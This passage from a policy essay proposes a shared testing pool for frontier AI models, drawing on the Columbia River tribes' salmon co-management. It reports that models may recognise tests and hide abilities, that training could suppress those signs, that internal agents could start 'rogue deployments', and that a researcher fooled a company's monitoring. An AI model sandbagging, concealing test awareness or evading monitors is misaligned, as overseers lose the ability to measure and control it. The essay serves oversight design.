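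It took years to limit ocean fishing. CRITFC recounts that the Columbia River tribes sued the Secretary of Commerce over ocean fishing rules every year from 1979 through 1982. As a result, the federal government had a legal duty to ensure that a reasonable number of salmon reached the tribes' fishing places. In 1985, a treaty between the United States and Canada reduced the Canadian and Alaskan catch of Columbia River fish and gave tribes a place in the international body that manages those fish. A more detailed river plan followed in 1988, after five years of negotiation.

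The current agreement deals with both old gaps. For summer Chinook runs above 29,000, non-treaty catches in the ocean south of the Canadian border count towards the non-treaty share. For spring Chinook, the parties assume the ocean catch is minimal, but any new ocean fishing that raises it would count in the same way. The agreement also specifies how many young fish each hatchery will release. For spring Chinook in the Snake River basin alone, the yearly targets total almost 10.9 million.

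### A threshold for models

The parties to the river agreement decided how to measure a run and how to respond to it years before they knew how big any particular run would be. They knew roughly who would lose more in a bad year. Each side gets 5,500 fish from a summer Chinook run of 40,000, but from a run of 20,000 the tribes get 2,000 and everyone else gets 1,000. But nobody knew in 2018 which years would be bad, so they couldn't shape the schedule to suit a known result.

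Without an agreement of this kind, developers can easily end up arguing about the test instead of the model's danger. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how it counted cheating. If a pool had set a threshold of 100 hours without deciding how to count cheating, the developer would have insisted on the estimate of 11 hours, and its rivals might have preferred the one above 270. Before the test, they would all have had much less reason to care which method was used.

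A pool's agreement would need a common test method, a threshold and a response. The method has to be specific. The river agreement names the place where managers count each stock, because fish die on the way upstream. Its goal for sockeye is 75,000 at Bonneville Dam or 65,000 at Priest Rapids Dam, and under average conditions the same run would meet either figure. A model's score similarly depends on test conditions, so the pool would have to agree on the computing budget, the tools and the treatment of exploits before testing any model.

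One possible schedule uses the simulated attacks by novices described earlier. The measure is how many percentage points the model's help adds to the novices' success rate. The numbers are illustrative.

| Increase in novices' success | What the developer has promised to do |
|---|---|
| Under 10 points | Release as planned |
| 10 to 20 points | Wait ten working days after the report and strengthen safeguards |
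| Over 20 points | Limit release to vetted customers until a retest with new safeguards is below 20 |

The pool's staff would report which row the model fell into, and the developer would carry out the response, much as each tribe writes its own fishing regulations. Developers seem likely to accept a fixed wait, but the bottom row requires more than that. Some would probably sign only if they could override that requirement with a public explanation.

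The schedule also needs a rule for uncertainty, because these studies are noisy. If 20 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 29 of another 100 succeed with it, the measured increase is 9 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 21 points, which covers all three rows. Fishery managers deal with an uncertain forecast by assuming fewer fish. The equivalent for a pool would be to assume a more dangerous model by using the top of the interval, which would put this developer in the bottom row despite a measured increase of 9 points.

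The developer could respond to this seemingly harsh result by paying for a larger study. With about 560 novices in each group, the same success rates would give a range of roughly 4 to 14 points and put the model in the middle row. The rule would therefore reward developers for good evidence, and rivals might want to share the expense of a study with more than a thousand participants.

Developers would know more about their own futures than the governments on the river know about theirs. The company with the most advanced model can guess that it will reach any threshold first. The members could reduce this problem by setting thresholds well above what any current model can do, so that the limits would not restrict any of them immediately. But they would then be writing rules for abilities no one has yet seen, and might have to guess what to measure.

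### A test subject that can tell

Unlike a salmon being counted at a dam, a model might change its behaviour because it is being tested. GPT-5.5 answered correctly in Apollo's test even though it often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, but another model might hide a dangerous ability or behave better than usual.

The fishery also has the advantage that the count at the dam eventually corrects the forecast. By early July everyone could see that 275,000 sockeye weren't coming. A testing pool has no such later count. Misuse after release would reveal some mistakes, but a model that deliberately did badly in a test might cause no visible trouble for months, and if an incident then revealed the error, the harm would already have been done.

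The members could agree beforehand that a reassuring result doesn't count if the model showed too many signs of recognising the test. The staff would then have to redesign the test and run it again, or treat the model as one row lower in the schedule. Because the signs come mainly from the model's reasoning traces, a developer could get around this rule by training the model not to mention tests, which would remove the evidence without removing the awareness. So the rule would work only if members also promised not to train their models to hide these signs, and the pool would have trouble checking that.

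### Thresholds that go out of date

The spring Chinook rates in the current agreement come directly from the previous one, so the parties will have used the same rates from 2008 until the catch limits expire at the end of 2027. A pool couldn't keep the same thresholds for two decades, or probably even for two years. Going by METR's lower estimates, a 10-hour threshold would have gone from distant to obsolete between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

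Thresholds that describe a harm should stay useful longer than thresholds based on a test score. An increase in the number of novices who can carry out an attack remains informative after models have mastered every question in a test set. The simulation will still need updating as defences improve and attackers learn.

The river agreement has a procedure for detecting when its assumptions have failed. Its scientists compare certain fish stocks with their condition between 1988 and 2007. If one declines for three years in a row, any party may ask for an investigation, which the committee must finish within a year of approval. A testing pool would need a faster procedure. For example, any member could demand a review when two successive models reached the top of a test's range, and the staff might have six weeks to propose a replacement test.

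The review process matters as much as the trigger. Changing the river agreement requires every party's written consent, although any party can withdraw by giving notice. Under the same rule, a developer that benefited from an obsolete threshold would have a strong reason to withhold its consent. The pool could instead give each threshold an expiry date. If the members hadn't agreed on a new threshold by then, the staff's latest proposal would apply for six months. Giving the staff this power is risky, but less so than letting a safety limit expire with nothing to replace it.

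Test sets lose their value with use, a problem comparable to the lost runs of 1977. A pool that agreed on thresholds without paying for new tests would soon be applying careful rules to worthless scores. The document that sets the thresholds should also require the pool to replace tests, just as the hatchery targets now appear alongside the catch limits.

### Beyond the pool's reach

A developer outside the pool is in a similar position to the ocean fleets of 1977. If four members each wait ten working days before release and a fifth company doesn't, that company gains customers while they wait, and the public is exposed to an untested model anyway. An American pool might not include a competitor such as DeepSeek.

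Members would probably want a clause that released them from a limit when an outsider launched a comparable model. This is reasonable from any one company's point of view, because holding back a model protects fewer people if the same dangerous ability is already on sale. But the clause would also let the least careful developer in the world set the limit for everybody. A narrower clause could require the pool to test the outsider's model first, and suspend only the limits that the test showed to be pointless. The pool could do this once the model was public, by buying access to it or, in some cases, downloading it. Like the managers who now count the ocean catch, the pool would at least know how much risk came from elsewhere.

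Because the pool schedules its tests around planned releases, a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without triggering one. Apollo Research argues for testing throughout development, as mentioned earlier, partly because of this gap. On the river, the parties now estimate the runs of several stocks at the river's mouth instead of at the dam. A pool could likewise move its test from the release date to the day when more than, say, a hundred employees begin to use a model, or when the model first does research without close supervision. Only the developer would know when that day came, so the members would depend on one another's honesty until somebody could inspect.

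### Who would sit across the table?

The tribes couldn't control the ocean fleets by agreement with the states. The federal government had authority over ocean fishing, and the tribes needed a court to make it act. A pool would face the same limit with developers that refused to join, so the kind of government partner it had would matter.

US arrangements changed quickly in 2026. After testing agreements in May, an executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also restricted the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's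 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing.

This is nearly the opposite of the river's method. A fisher can look up what will happen if the sockeye run drops below 50,000, but a developer has no comparable way to find out what test result would cause the government to pull a model. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials and developers may know of a threshold, but customers and smaller companies can't plan around it.

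The White House accord of 29 September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, is more public. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The gap is short, and serious audits may not begin until later, but a company that already knows its auditor will have a better idea of which standards would suit it.

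Only four of the accord's six companies were among the Frontier Model Forum's six members in mid-2025, so a pool built on either group would leave out two companies from the other. The timing fits better, since a three-week test followed by a wait of ten working days takes 35 days, five more than the government's window. If the pool and the government's testers worked in that window together, using the same method, developers would lose little extra time.

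For this to become co-management, the government would have to do more than receive access. It could appoint scientists to a technical committee with the developers, share its own data and methods, and say in advance how it would respond to each row of the schedule. It could promise, for instance, not to force the withdrawal of a model whose results fell in the top row. Developers would gain some protection from sudden orders like the one in June, which might be the leading companies' best reason to join. The government would get comparable results from every member and could still use its powers against developers that did not join.

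The government might well refuse to limit itself like this, and some of its information about threats will be secret. On the Columbia, the federal government kept an override. If federal agencies conclude under the Endangered Species Act that hatchery programmes must change, the agreement's usual steps for amendments and disputes don't apply, although the tribes kept their right to go to court. CRITFC's *Management Structures for Columbia Basin Anadromous Fish* objects that the Act concentrates authority over recovery in a single agency, which in the commission's view had shown "neither the capacity nor the intent" to rebuild the upriver runs. Developers should expect a similar override for national security. They could still ask the government to give written reasons each time it used the override, and to share the evidence with the joint committee wherever secrecy allowed.

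## Independence: who pays the staff and who directs them

Limits agreed in advance are only as reliable as the measurements used to apply them, so members of a common body need to trust the staff who do the measuring. That trust depends largely on who pays the staff and who can dismiss them.

A shared technical staff can come under pressure from any one member, from the members together, or from an outside funder, and protection against one of these may not protect against the others. Football referees face a similar problem. The league employs them, so no single club can sack a referee for a decision it dislikes. But the clubs own the league, so together they could replace her. If a bookmaker sponsored the referees, they would also need protection from the bookmaker.

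The commission's staff have some protection from any one of the four tribes, because the commission acts only by consensus and a single tribe can't order it to change a forecast. The tribes also have their own experts, who can check the commission's work. In *Testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee*, the commission's executive director, Aja DeCoteau (2022), said the commission and its members together employed more than 700 people. The commission had about seventy staff twenty years earlier, so most of the 700 probably work for individual tribes.

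The tribes didn't try to make the staff independent of the four of them as a group. The commission's mission, quoted to Congress in *Testimony of Executive Director Aja DeCoteau* (DeCoteau, 2025), is to give the tribes "a unified voice" and protect their treaty rights. There is nothing wrong with staff arguing the tribes' case, just as a defence lawyer argues her client's, as long as everyone knows whose side they are on. The tribes do need independence from outside funders, but they have only part of it.

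### Where the commission's money comes from

Federal money has supported the commission since its early years, at first through contracts with the Bureau of Indian Affairs under the self-determination law of 1975. DeCoteau told the committee in 2022 that the early money came every year "with autonomy to use as we saw fit." The tribes used it to take part in *U.S. v. Oregon*, study the watersheds, start hatcheries and argue about how federal agencies ran the dams, so one part of the federal government was paying them to challenge other parts.

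The Bureau's money now comes through a budget line called Rights Protection Implementation, which the commission shares with four other inter-tribal commissions. In about 2021 the five asked for at least $66 million a year in *Recommendations to the Biden Administration and the 117th Congress*. They were still asking for $66 million in March 2026, according to notes on a congressional hearing, *American Indian and Alaska Native Public Witness Hearing* (2026). That was a smaller request after inflation.

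Most of the published figures are amounts requested rather than received. The commission's chairman asked for $10.2 million for fisheries management, $5.6 million more than the level at the time (Mitchell, 2018, *Testimony of The Honorable Casey Mitchell*). That implies funding of about $4.6 million in 2018, which had to support the member tribes' programmes as well as the commission's. By 2025 the request had fallen to $6.4 million. Takala also listed some money already received, including $1.575 million for policing in the 2024 fiscal year and $1.7 million for running the fishing sites in 2023.

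The Bonneville Power Administration has probably been the commission's largest source of money. Its payments are partly compensation, since the tribes helped win a 1980 federal requirement that it make up for the dams' damage to fish. The Columbia Basin Fish and Wildlife Program's *Fish Accord* page lists a planning budget of $158.9 million for expenses and $15.1 million for capital projects for the commission's part in the 2008 Fish Accords. The combined budget covers 40 projects over fiscal years 2008 to 2027 and averages $8.7 million a year.

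Bonneville supervises its money more closely than the Bureau did in the early years. The Columbia Basin Fish and Wildlife Program lists the line items of a 2023–24 contract for an inter-tribal data project, which divides about $313,000 among six tasks. These include $210,223 for database work, $20,000 for a progress report and $6,146 for status reports for Bonneville. A funder that pays by the task has much more say in what the staff study than one that gives a yearly sum.

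Donations are too small to change this. The $1.5 million that the commission's Spirit of the Salmon Fund helped attract by 2002 is about two months of Bonneville's average funding. First Nations' *Grantee Profile* records a grant of $31,989 in 2023 to help the commission raise the value of tribal fish.

### Paid by the other side

The tribes have long disputed how federal agencies run the dams, and such disputes can put their federal funding at risk. In June 2025 the federal government withdrew from the agreement of December 2023. CRITFC's *Statements on Trump administration withdrawal from Resilient Columbia Basin Agreement* (2025) quotes the chair as saying that the agreement had provided "critical funding" for hatcheries and habitat. The agreement had also paused the environmental groups' lawsuit over the dams, so the groups asked the court to restart it. All four tribes joined the request,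 according to Earthjustice's *Groups Return to Court to Protect Imperiled Columbia Basin Salmon*.

Bonneville let the Fish Accords expire on 30 September 2025, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *BPA's Columbia Basin Fish Accords (Salmon Recovery Projects) With States, Tribes Expire*. It then withheld money that the Yakama had not yet spent, which the tribe's supporters put at more than $50 million. They said Bonneville withheld it because, in its view, the tribe had broken a promise to stay out of such lawsuits by backing the request, which no party to the case had opposed. Bonneville said it had hoped to keep talking about long-term funding, as Columbia Basin Bulletin's *As Dispute Over Fish Accord Funds Lingers* reports.

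The expiry alone would be weak evidence of retaliation, because Bonneville's agreements with the states ended too. *Oregon coast lawmakers push back on fish hatchery cuts* (Dole, 2026) also describes Bonneville's plan to cut $2.4 million a year from a hatchery programme on the lower river. But if the supporters' account is right, the withheld $50 million was a direct penalty for taking a legal position.

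The Nez Perce had never signed the Accords, so they had no such money to lose, but they still depended on other federal agencies. The Spokesman-Review reported that the tribe learned in 2025, with a quarter of the fiscal year left, that it would lose 33% of the funding for a federal hatchery it runs. It would also lose 16% of its money from another hatchery programme. Cuts also hit tribes far from the Columbia. Rickert (2026) reports in *Brookings Report* that the Department of Government Efficiency cancelled nearly $469 million in federal grants and contracts to tribes and Native organisations.

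Congress then protected much of the salmon money. The administration had wanted to eliminate one $65 million recovery fund, but Congress kept it at that level for 2026. Brannan's *Federal Funding For Columbia River Basin Salmon Recovery In 2026 Budget* credits an unusual coalition that included salmon advocates and the hydropower lobby. The 2026 budget also included money for an ocean-monitoring network whose Columbia River station the commission runs. Having several funders gave the commission some protection, although most were parts of the same government.

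In these disputes, the funders put pressure on what the tribes could say in court and how many people they could employ, but apparently not on the staff's data. Dependence on the funders is still a serious weakness, because a tribe that can't afford biologists can't produce its own data.

### Why opponents can use the data

People outside the tribes have reason to be wary of figures from a body that argues the tribes' case. Publishing peer-reviewed research is one way to address that concern. DeCoteau told Congress in 2022 that the commission's scientists had published 127 peer-reviewed papers since 2010, or about ten a year. She added that a regional review of more than 120 fish projects had rated fourteen as exemplary, including seven run by scientists from the commission and its member tribes. But by her account, the tribes and the commission carry out most of the fieldwork that Bonneville's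 fish programme pays for, so half the top ratings may be no more than their share.

A better safeguard is to collect data with people who work for someone else. Sea lions gather below Bonneville Dam to eat salmon, and the crew that traps and kills them is made up of staff from the commission, Oregon, Washington and Idaho. The Army Corps of Engineers, one of the federal agencies on the other side of the argument over the dams, has counted the sea lions there since 2002. DeCoteau testified in 2025 that the removals had saved between 41,887 and 52,044 fish in about five years. The two figures come from different models, and the higher is 24% above the lower. Giving both shows readers how much the estimate depends on the method. Still, the states and tribes all want fewer sea lions at the dam, so they have little reason to challenge each other's estimates.

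A harder test comes when experts disagree about what should happen. In the early 2000s, the commission took its own yearly plan for running the federal dams to the Technical Management Team, where specialists from different governments discuss dam operations. It had done so for at least five years when the Columbia Basin Bulletin published *Kootenai Tribe, IDFG, Feds Work on Sturgeon Recovery Project*, a digest of the river's news. The commission and the people who ran the dams could check each other's plans for mistakes. The tribes' staff don't have to be neutral for this to work, but the other side's staff must be just as good.

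### Staff who would grade their own paymasters

A pool's evaluators would have a harder job in one respect than the commission's scientists, who mostly study fish, rivers and dams owned by others. The evaluators would test products belonging to the companies that paid them, and the public would want to know whether those products were safe.

The pool would also lack natural opponents. Each developer would like strict tests for its rivals, but they would all face the same tests and might find it easier to agree on lenient ones. So the pool's staff would need to be independent of the members as a group, a protection the tribes never wanted for their commissions' staff.

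Outside testers now depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give this access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He attributes short testing periods and limited access to this dependence.

Developers also influence the method. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding tool. There is a good technical reason for this, but an evaluator who disagrees can't appeal to anyone. OpenAI also decides when evaluators need to see a model's reasoning traces.

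Voluntary access can still produce unwelcome findings. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. With Anthropic's permission, a METR researcher also worked inside the company for some weeks and disabled or fooled its monitoring software with modest effort. METR published the result. Outsiders cannot see how many requests for access developers have refused, or how many awkward questions testers have chosen not to ask.

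A pool would replace some of this goodwill with a contract. Its staff would have a right to test each member's models, even when they weren't on good terms with the company. But they would depend on the same companies for their salaries, and whether that is an improvement depends on how the money reaches them.

### Four ways to pay for a pool

Four members with very different revenues could split the cost of a hypothetical $40 million-a-year pool equally, in proportion to revenue, or in proportion to revenue with a cap on any one member's share.

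| Member's yearly revenue | Levy by size | Equal dues | Levy with a 35% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| $30 billion | $12 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| $15 billion | $6 million | $10 million | $9 million |
| $5 billion | $2 million | $10 million | $3 million |
| **Budget lost if the largest member leaves** | **50%** | **25%** | **35%** |

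A levy based on size is affordable for the smallest developer but gives the largest one a dangerous amount of influence. The largest developer could close half the pool by leaving, and the staff would know this whenever they tested its models. Equal dues avoid that problem, but the smallest member would pay 0.2% of its revenue and the largest only 0.02%. The limited levy seems the best compromise.

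Whatever the formula, the members shouldn't hold the money. The Yakama were vulnerable partly because Bonneville still controlled funds that the tribe had expected to spend. Developers could pay two years' dues in advance to a trustee, who would pass the money to the pool on a fixed schedule. If the largest member then left under the limited levy, the pool would be $14 million a year short. The $80 million reserve could cover that gap for more than five years, which would be long enough to find new members or shrink gradually.

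The trustee should also give the pool a general budget, as the Bureau did for the tribes in the early years. If developers paid for each test separately, they could spend generously on the tests they expected to pass.

Government money would make the staff less dependent on the companies, but the events of 2025 show the risk of relying on it. A new administration can reverse its predecessor's promises, and a government that buys a developer's products, or wants its own country's companies to win, may not welcome bad news about them. A government grant would be safer if it covered only a minority of the cost. If it covered a quarter, losing it would cut the budget by the same share as losing one of four members paying equal dues.

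### Hiring, dismissal and borrowed staff

The members' easiest way to influence results would be through the pool's director. A single five-year term would help, because a director who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the board. The board could dismiss the director only for stated reasons, such as misconduct, and someone from outside the member companies would have to confirm the reason was genuine. The director would hire and dismiss the rest of the staff. If the board couldn't agree on a successor, the deputy would take over until it did, so no member could weaken the pool by keeping the post empty.

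Keeping good staff would be difficult because the members would probably pay better than the pool. At the March 2026 hearing, the president of the Lac du Flambeau Band in Wisconsin complained that tribes train officers and then lose them to sheriffs' departments that pay more. If evaluators stayed four years on average, a pool of twelve would lose three a year, and many would go to the companies whose models they had tested. An evaluator hoping for a job at a developer might hesitate to report results that would embarrass it.

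A long ban on joining a member company would deter good candidates, since those companies offer many of the best jobs in the field. Under a milder rule, evaluators would stop working on a company's models as soon as they began talking to it about a job, and might also have to wait six months before starting there. Matching the developers' salaries would probably do more than either rule, though it would be expensive.

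The members could also lend staff to the pool. A developer's engineers know where its models are likely to fail, and secondment would quickly give the pool people with rare skills. But a seconded engineer expects to go back, and her employer may decide her next promotion. She could build test tools or write new questions, but she shouldn't grade her own company's model. The pool should pay her during the secondment, and her employer should have no part in assessing her work there. Sending the pool's staff to work inside a developer is less risky because they keep their own employer, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic.

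### Other kinds of tester

A pool is only one way to organise testing, and each alternative has a real advantage over it.

A government institute doesn't need the developers' money and can use secret information about threats, and lawmakers could give it a legal right to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that government staff can do demanding work. OpenAI reports that the institute's experts found a single method of getting past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked for every harmful hacking request in the test. But OpenAI had supplied those requests, so even a state tester relied partly on the developer. A government institute is probably the best choice where national security is at stake, if its budget can survive a change of government.

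Independence from the developers as a group is the best argument for a non-profit such as METR. Donors fund it, and no developer has a right to a seat on a board that oversees it. It could compare four companies in one study, and look at how they used AI internally instead of waiting for each release. It has also published its software for running evaluations, which at least one government unit uses. A pool might find it harder to publish a report that embarrassed all its members. But donors could also influence a non-profit's work, and without a right of access it can't insist on seeing a model.

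Paid auditors can multiply quickly because each new client brings its own fee. Their contracts can give them firm rights of access to documents and staff, and an auditor that signs a careless report may face a lawsuit. But the client chooses the auditor and can switch to a more agreeable one the next year.

There is good evidence that this weakness matters and that better rules can reduce it. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Auditors under the new rules were much less likely to pass a factory that was breaking the pollution limit, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The researchers changed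 several things at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

A pool could borrow all of these rules by collecting the members' money, assigning its evaluators to models by lot where their skills allowed, and paying an outside group to repeat some of the tests. The outside group would do the job that opposing experts do on the Columbia. A single favour to a member would probably go unnoticed, but a habit of favours would be hard to hide for long. If the pool tested sixteen models a year and outsiders repeated four of the tests, chosen at random, one softened result would have a 25% chance of being retested. If the staff softened four results, the chance that at least one would be retested would rise to about 73%.

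## Rivalry: trade secrets, publication and competition law

Anyone who repeats a test for the pool may see an unreleased model. This sharing is riskier for developers than for the four tribes, because the tribes are a different kind of rival.

The tribes want the same fish, but each gains when another restores a run. Salmon returning to the Clearwater River, in Nez Perce country, first swim through the stretch between Bonneville and McNary dams where all four tribes fish. A healthier wild stock can also raise everyone's catch limit. In 2026 the shortage of wild Snake River fish held the treaty harvest rate for spring Chinook at 8.3%. If the forecast had included another 1,600 of those fish, the rate would have risen to 9.1%. With a run that matched the forecast, that would have raised the four tribes' combined limit by about 1,300 fish. A tribe that kept a useful discovery about hatcheries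 to itself would therefore give up some of its own catch.

Developers share a reputation, so they have some interest in each other's safety. But they also compete for customers and staff, and a delay at one company often gives its rivals an opportunity. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," which implies that a company slowing down alone would lose some. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubted that rivals would cooperate. He compared a coordinated slowdown to the oil exporters' cartel and wrote that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part of it.

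A worrying test result could therefore hurt one member of the pool and help the other three, which would also share in governing the pool. Even if the staff were scrupulous, the developer with the bad result would have reason to be suspicious.

### What a developer would fear

The most obvious fear is a leak. Evaluators with deep access can learn how a model's safeguards work, and a rival that obtained enough of the model's reasoning traces could train its own model to imitate them.

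METR already works with several competing developers, and a pool could copy nearly all of the measures METR (2026) describes for protecting their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," even when both people in the conversation know which model it is. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

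A coming release would be harder to keep secret. METR restricts information about the timing of its tests as tightly as the results, and warns staff about easily missed ways to disclose that timing. They might put a revealing name on a calendar entry that appears outside a meeting room, or bet on a public prediction market. They might also deny having access to one model, so that their silence about another suggests they do have access to it.

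The queue for a shared testing pool would reveal members' release plans. Suppose the pool's 12 evaluators can test two models at once, and they tell one of the four member developers to wait. That developer knows that two of its three rivals are probably within weeks of a release. If the third rival launched a model the week before, the waiting developer can guess which two. The staff should keep the testing calendar to themselves. They could also fill quiet weeks with tests of models already on sale, so that a busy pool wouldn't always mean an imminent launch.

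A developer might also fear that its rivals would use a test against it. If the staff decided the findings, the other members could not vote for a damaging report, but they could still push for a test that suited their own models or leak a provisional score.

Something similar happened with the American electrical code in 1980, when a manufacturer wanted the code to approve plastic pipe for protecting the wiring in buildings. Steel pipe makers objected that plastic could give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The worry about fumes may have been sincere, but the recruits' votes decided the result. The plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*.

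### How rivals have tested each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's models and published the findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes as a limitation that both companies tested only models that were already public. This made the exchange much easier because neither had to reveal an unfinished model or a release date, though they did have to expose some of their test questions to each other. The exercise showed that direct competitors could test each other's models and publish the results, but it didn't cover the weeks before a release, when a developer can still fix a problem before customers encounter it.

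METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot study of internal models, including unreleased ones, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to the models, including their unedited reasoning traces, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its own non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

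METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. It is also frank about the compromises:

- A company could leave without any announcement until it approved the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part for a while and withdrew.
- Companies could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions.
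- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good relations with the companies. Announcing every withdrawal from a pool, as suggested earlier, would at least prevent silent exits. The separation of private reports from a public one is worth keeping, but it would need extra protection. None of the four companies governed METR, whereas a pool's board would consist of the rivals who mustn't see the private reports.

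### What readers lose when evidence is secret

The public can remain poorly informed even when a developer doesn't alter an evaluator's report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments.

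But the reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Someone who had read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much, a mistake that would matter more as the models became more capable.

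Anthropic redacted more of METR's next assessment, in November, which looked at how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

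Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret it. Secrecy is most harmful in cases like this, because outsiders need to see the evidence to form their own view when experts could reasonably disagree about it. Readers lose little by taking an evaluator's word for a clear result.

Commercial redactions can also unintentionally make a report look more reassuring. A finding that a model greatly speeds up AI research is both a reason for concern and a valuable trade secret. If an evaluator relies on six reassuring pieces of evidence and four worrying ones, and the developer redacts three of the worrying ones because they would help a rival, readers see six reassuring pieces and only one worrying one. If the evaluator may say only that it left out three items, readers still won't know whether those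 items were worrying.

A pool could reduce this problem by deciding who sees what before any test begins. One possible set of rules follows.

| Information | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and model code | The developer, plus assigned staff if a test requires it | No change |
| Date of the test | The developer and assigned staff | Public |
| Score and main findings | The developer and assigned staff | Public by a fixed date |
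| An attack that may work on other models | All members, without the tested model's name | Public once members have had time to fix it |
| Evidence the developer wants to redact | The developer and assigned staff | An outside reviewer decides, and the report states which way the missing evidence points |

The outside reviewer would need technical knowledge and no ties to the members. Redactions could expire after a year unless the developer showed that the information was still sensitive. Many secrets would lose their commercial value by then because the field moves so fast, but the evidence would still help people judge whether the pool had been right.

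### Why the law worries about cooperation

Even with perfect confidentiality, rivals who run a testing body together could face trouble under competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade." Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning that the companies can't justify them. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm.

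The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and state attorneys general can also sue. Customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses.

Exchanging information can weaken competition even without an agreement, because a company that can see its rivals' plans knows when it doesn't need to try as hard. In one current case, plaintiffs accuse turkey producers of sharing confidential data through a benchmarking service called Agri Stats and using it to cut supply and raise prices. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement in the case in March 2026 but took no position on who should win. A testing pool would also collect data from competitors and send reports back to them, and using an intermediary did not protect the turkey producers from being sued.

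**Delaying a product together** restricts output, because customers can't get it from a rival instead. A safety motive may not be a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had never bought the product. But he doesn't expect judges to readily accept that competition itself is too dangerous for an industry.

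Excluding a competitor becomes a legal risk when a group controls something the competitor needs. If large customers bought only models that the pool had tested, and the pool refused to test a newcomer's models, the newcomer could argue that its rivals had shut it out of the market.

### Some protection for research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives joint research partial protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the two federal antitrust agencies, they can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

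The Act covers systematic study, testing and the exchange of research information, which should include most of a pool's work. It doesn't cover exchanges of price or sales information that aren't necessary for the research, and it generally excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products.

In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to organisations that write technical standards, provided their procedures are open and balance different interests. Four developers meeting privately would probably not qualify. To qualify, a pool would have to let customers, smaller developers and outside experts help write its standards. Even then, the protection would cover only the pool itself, and its member companies could still be sued individually.

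### Guidance that no longer exists

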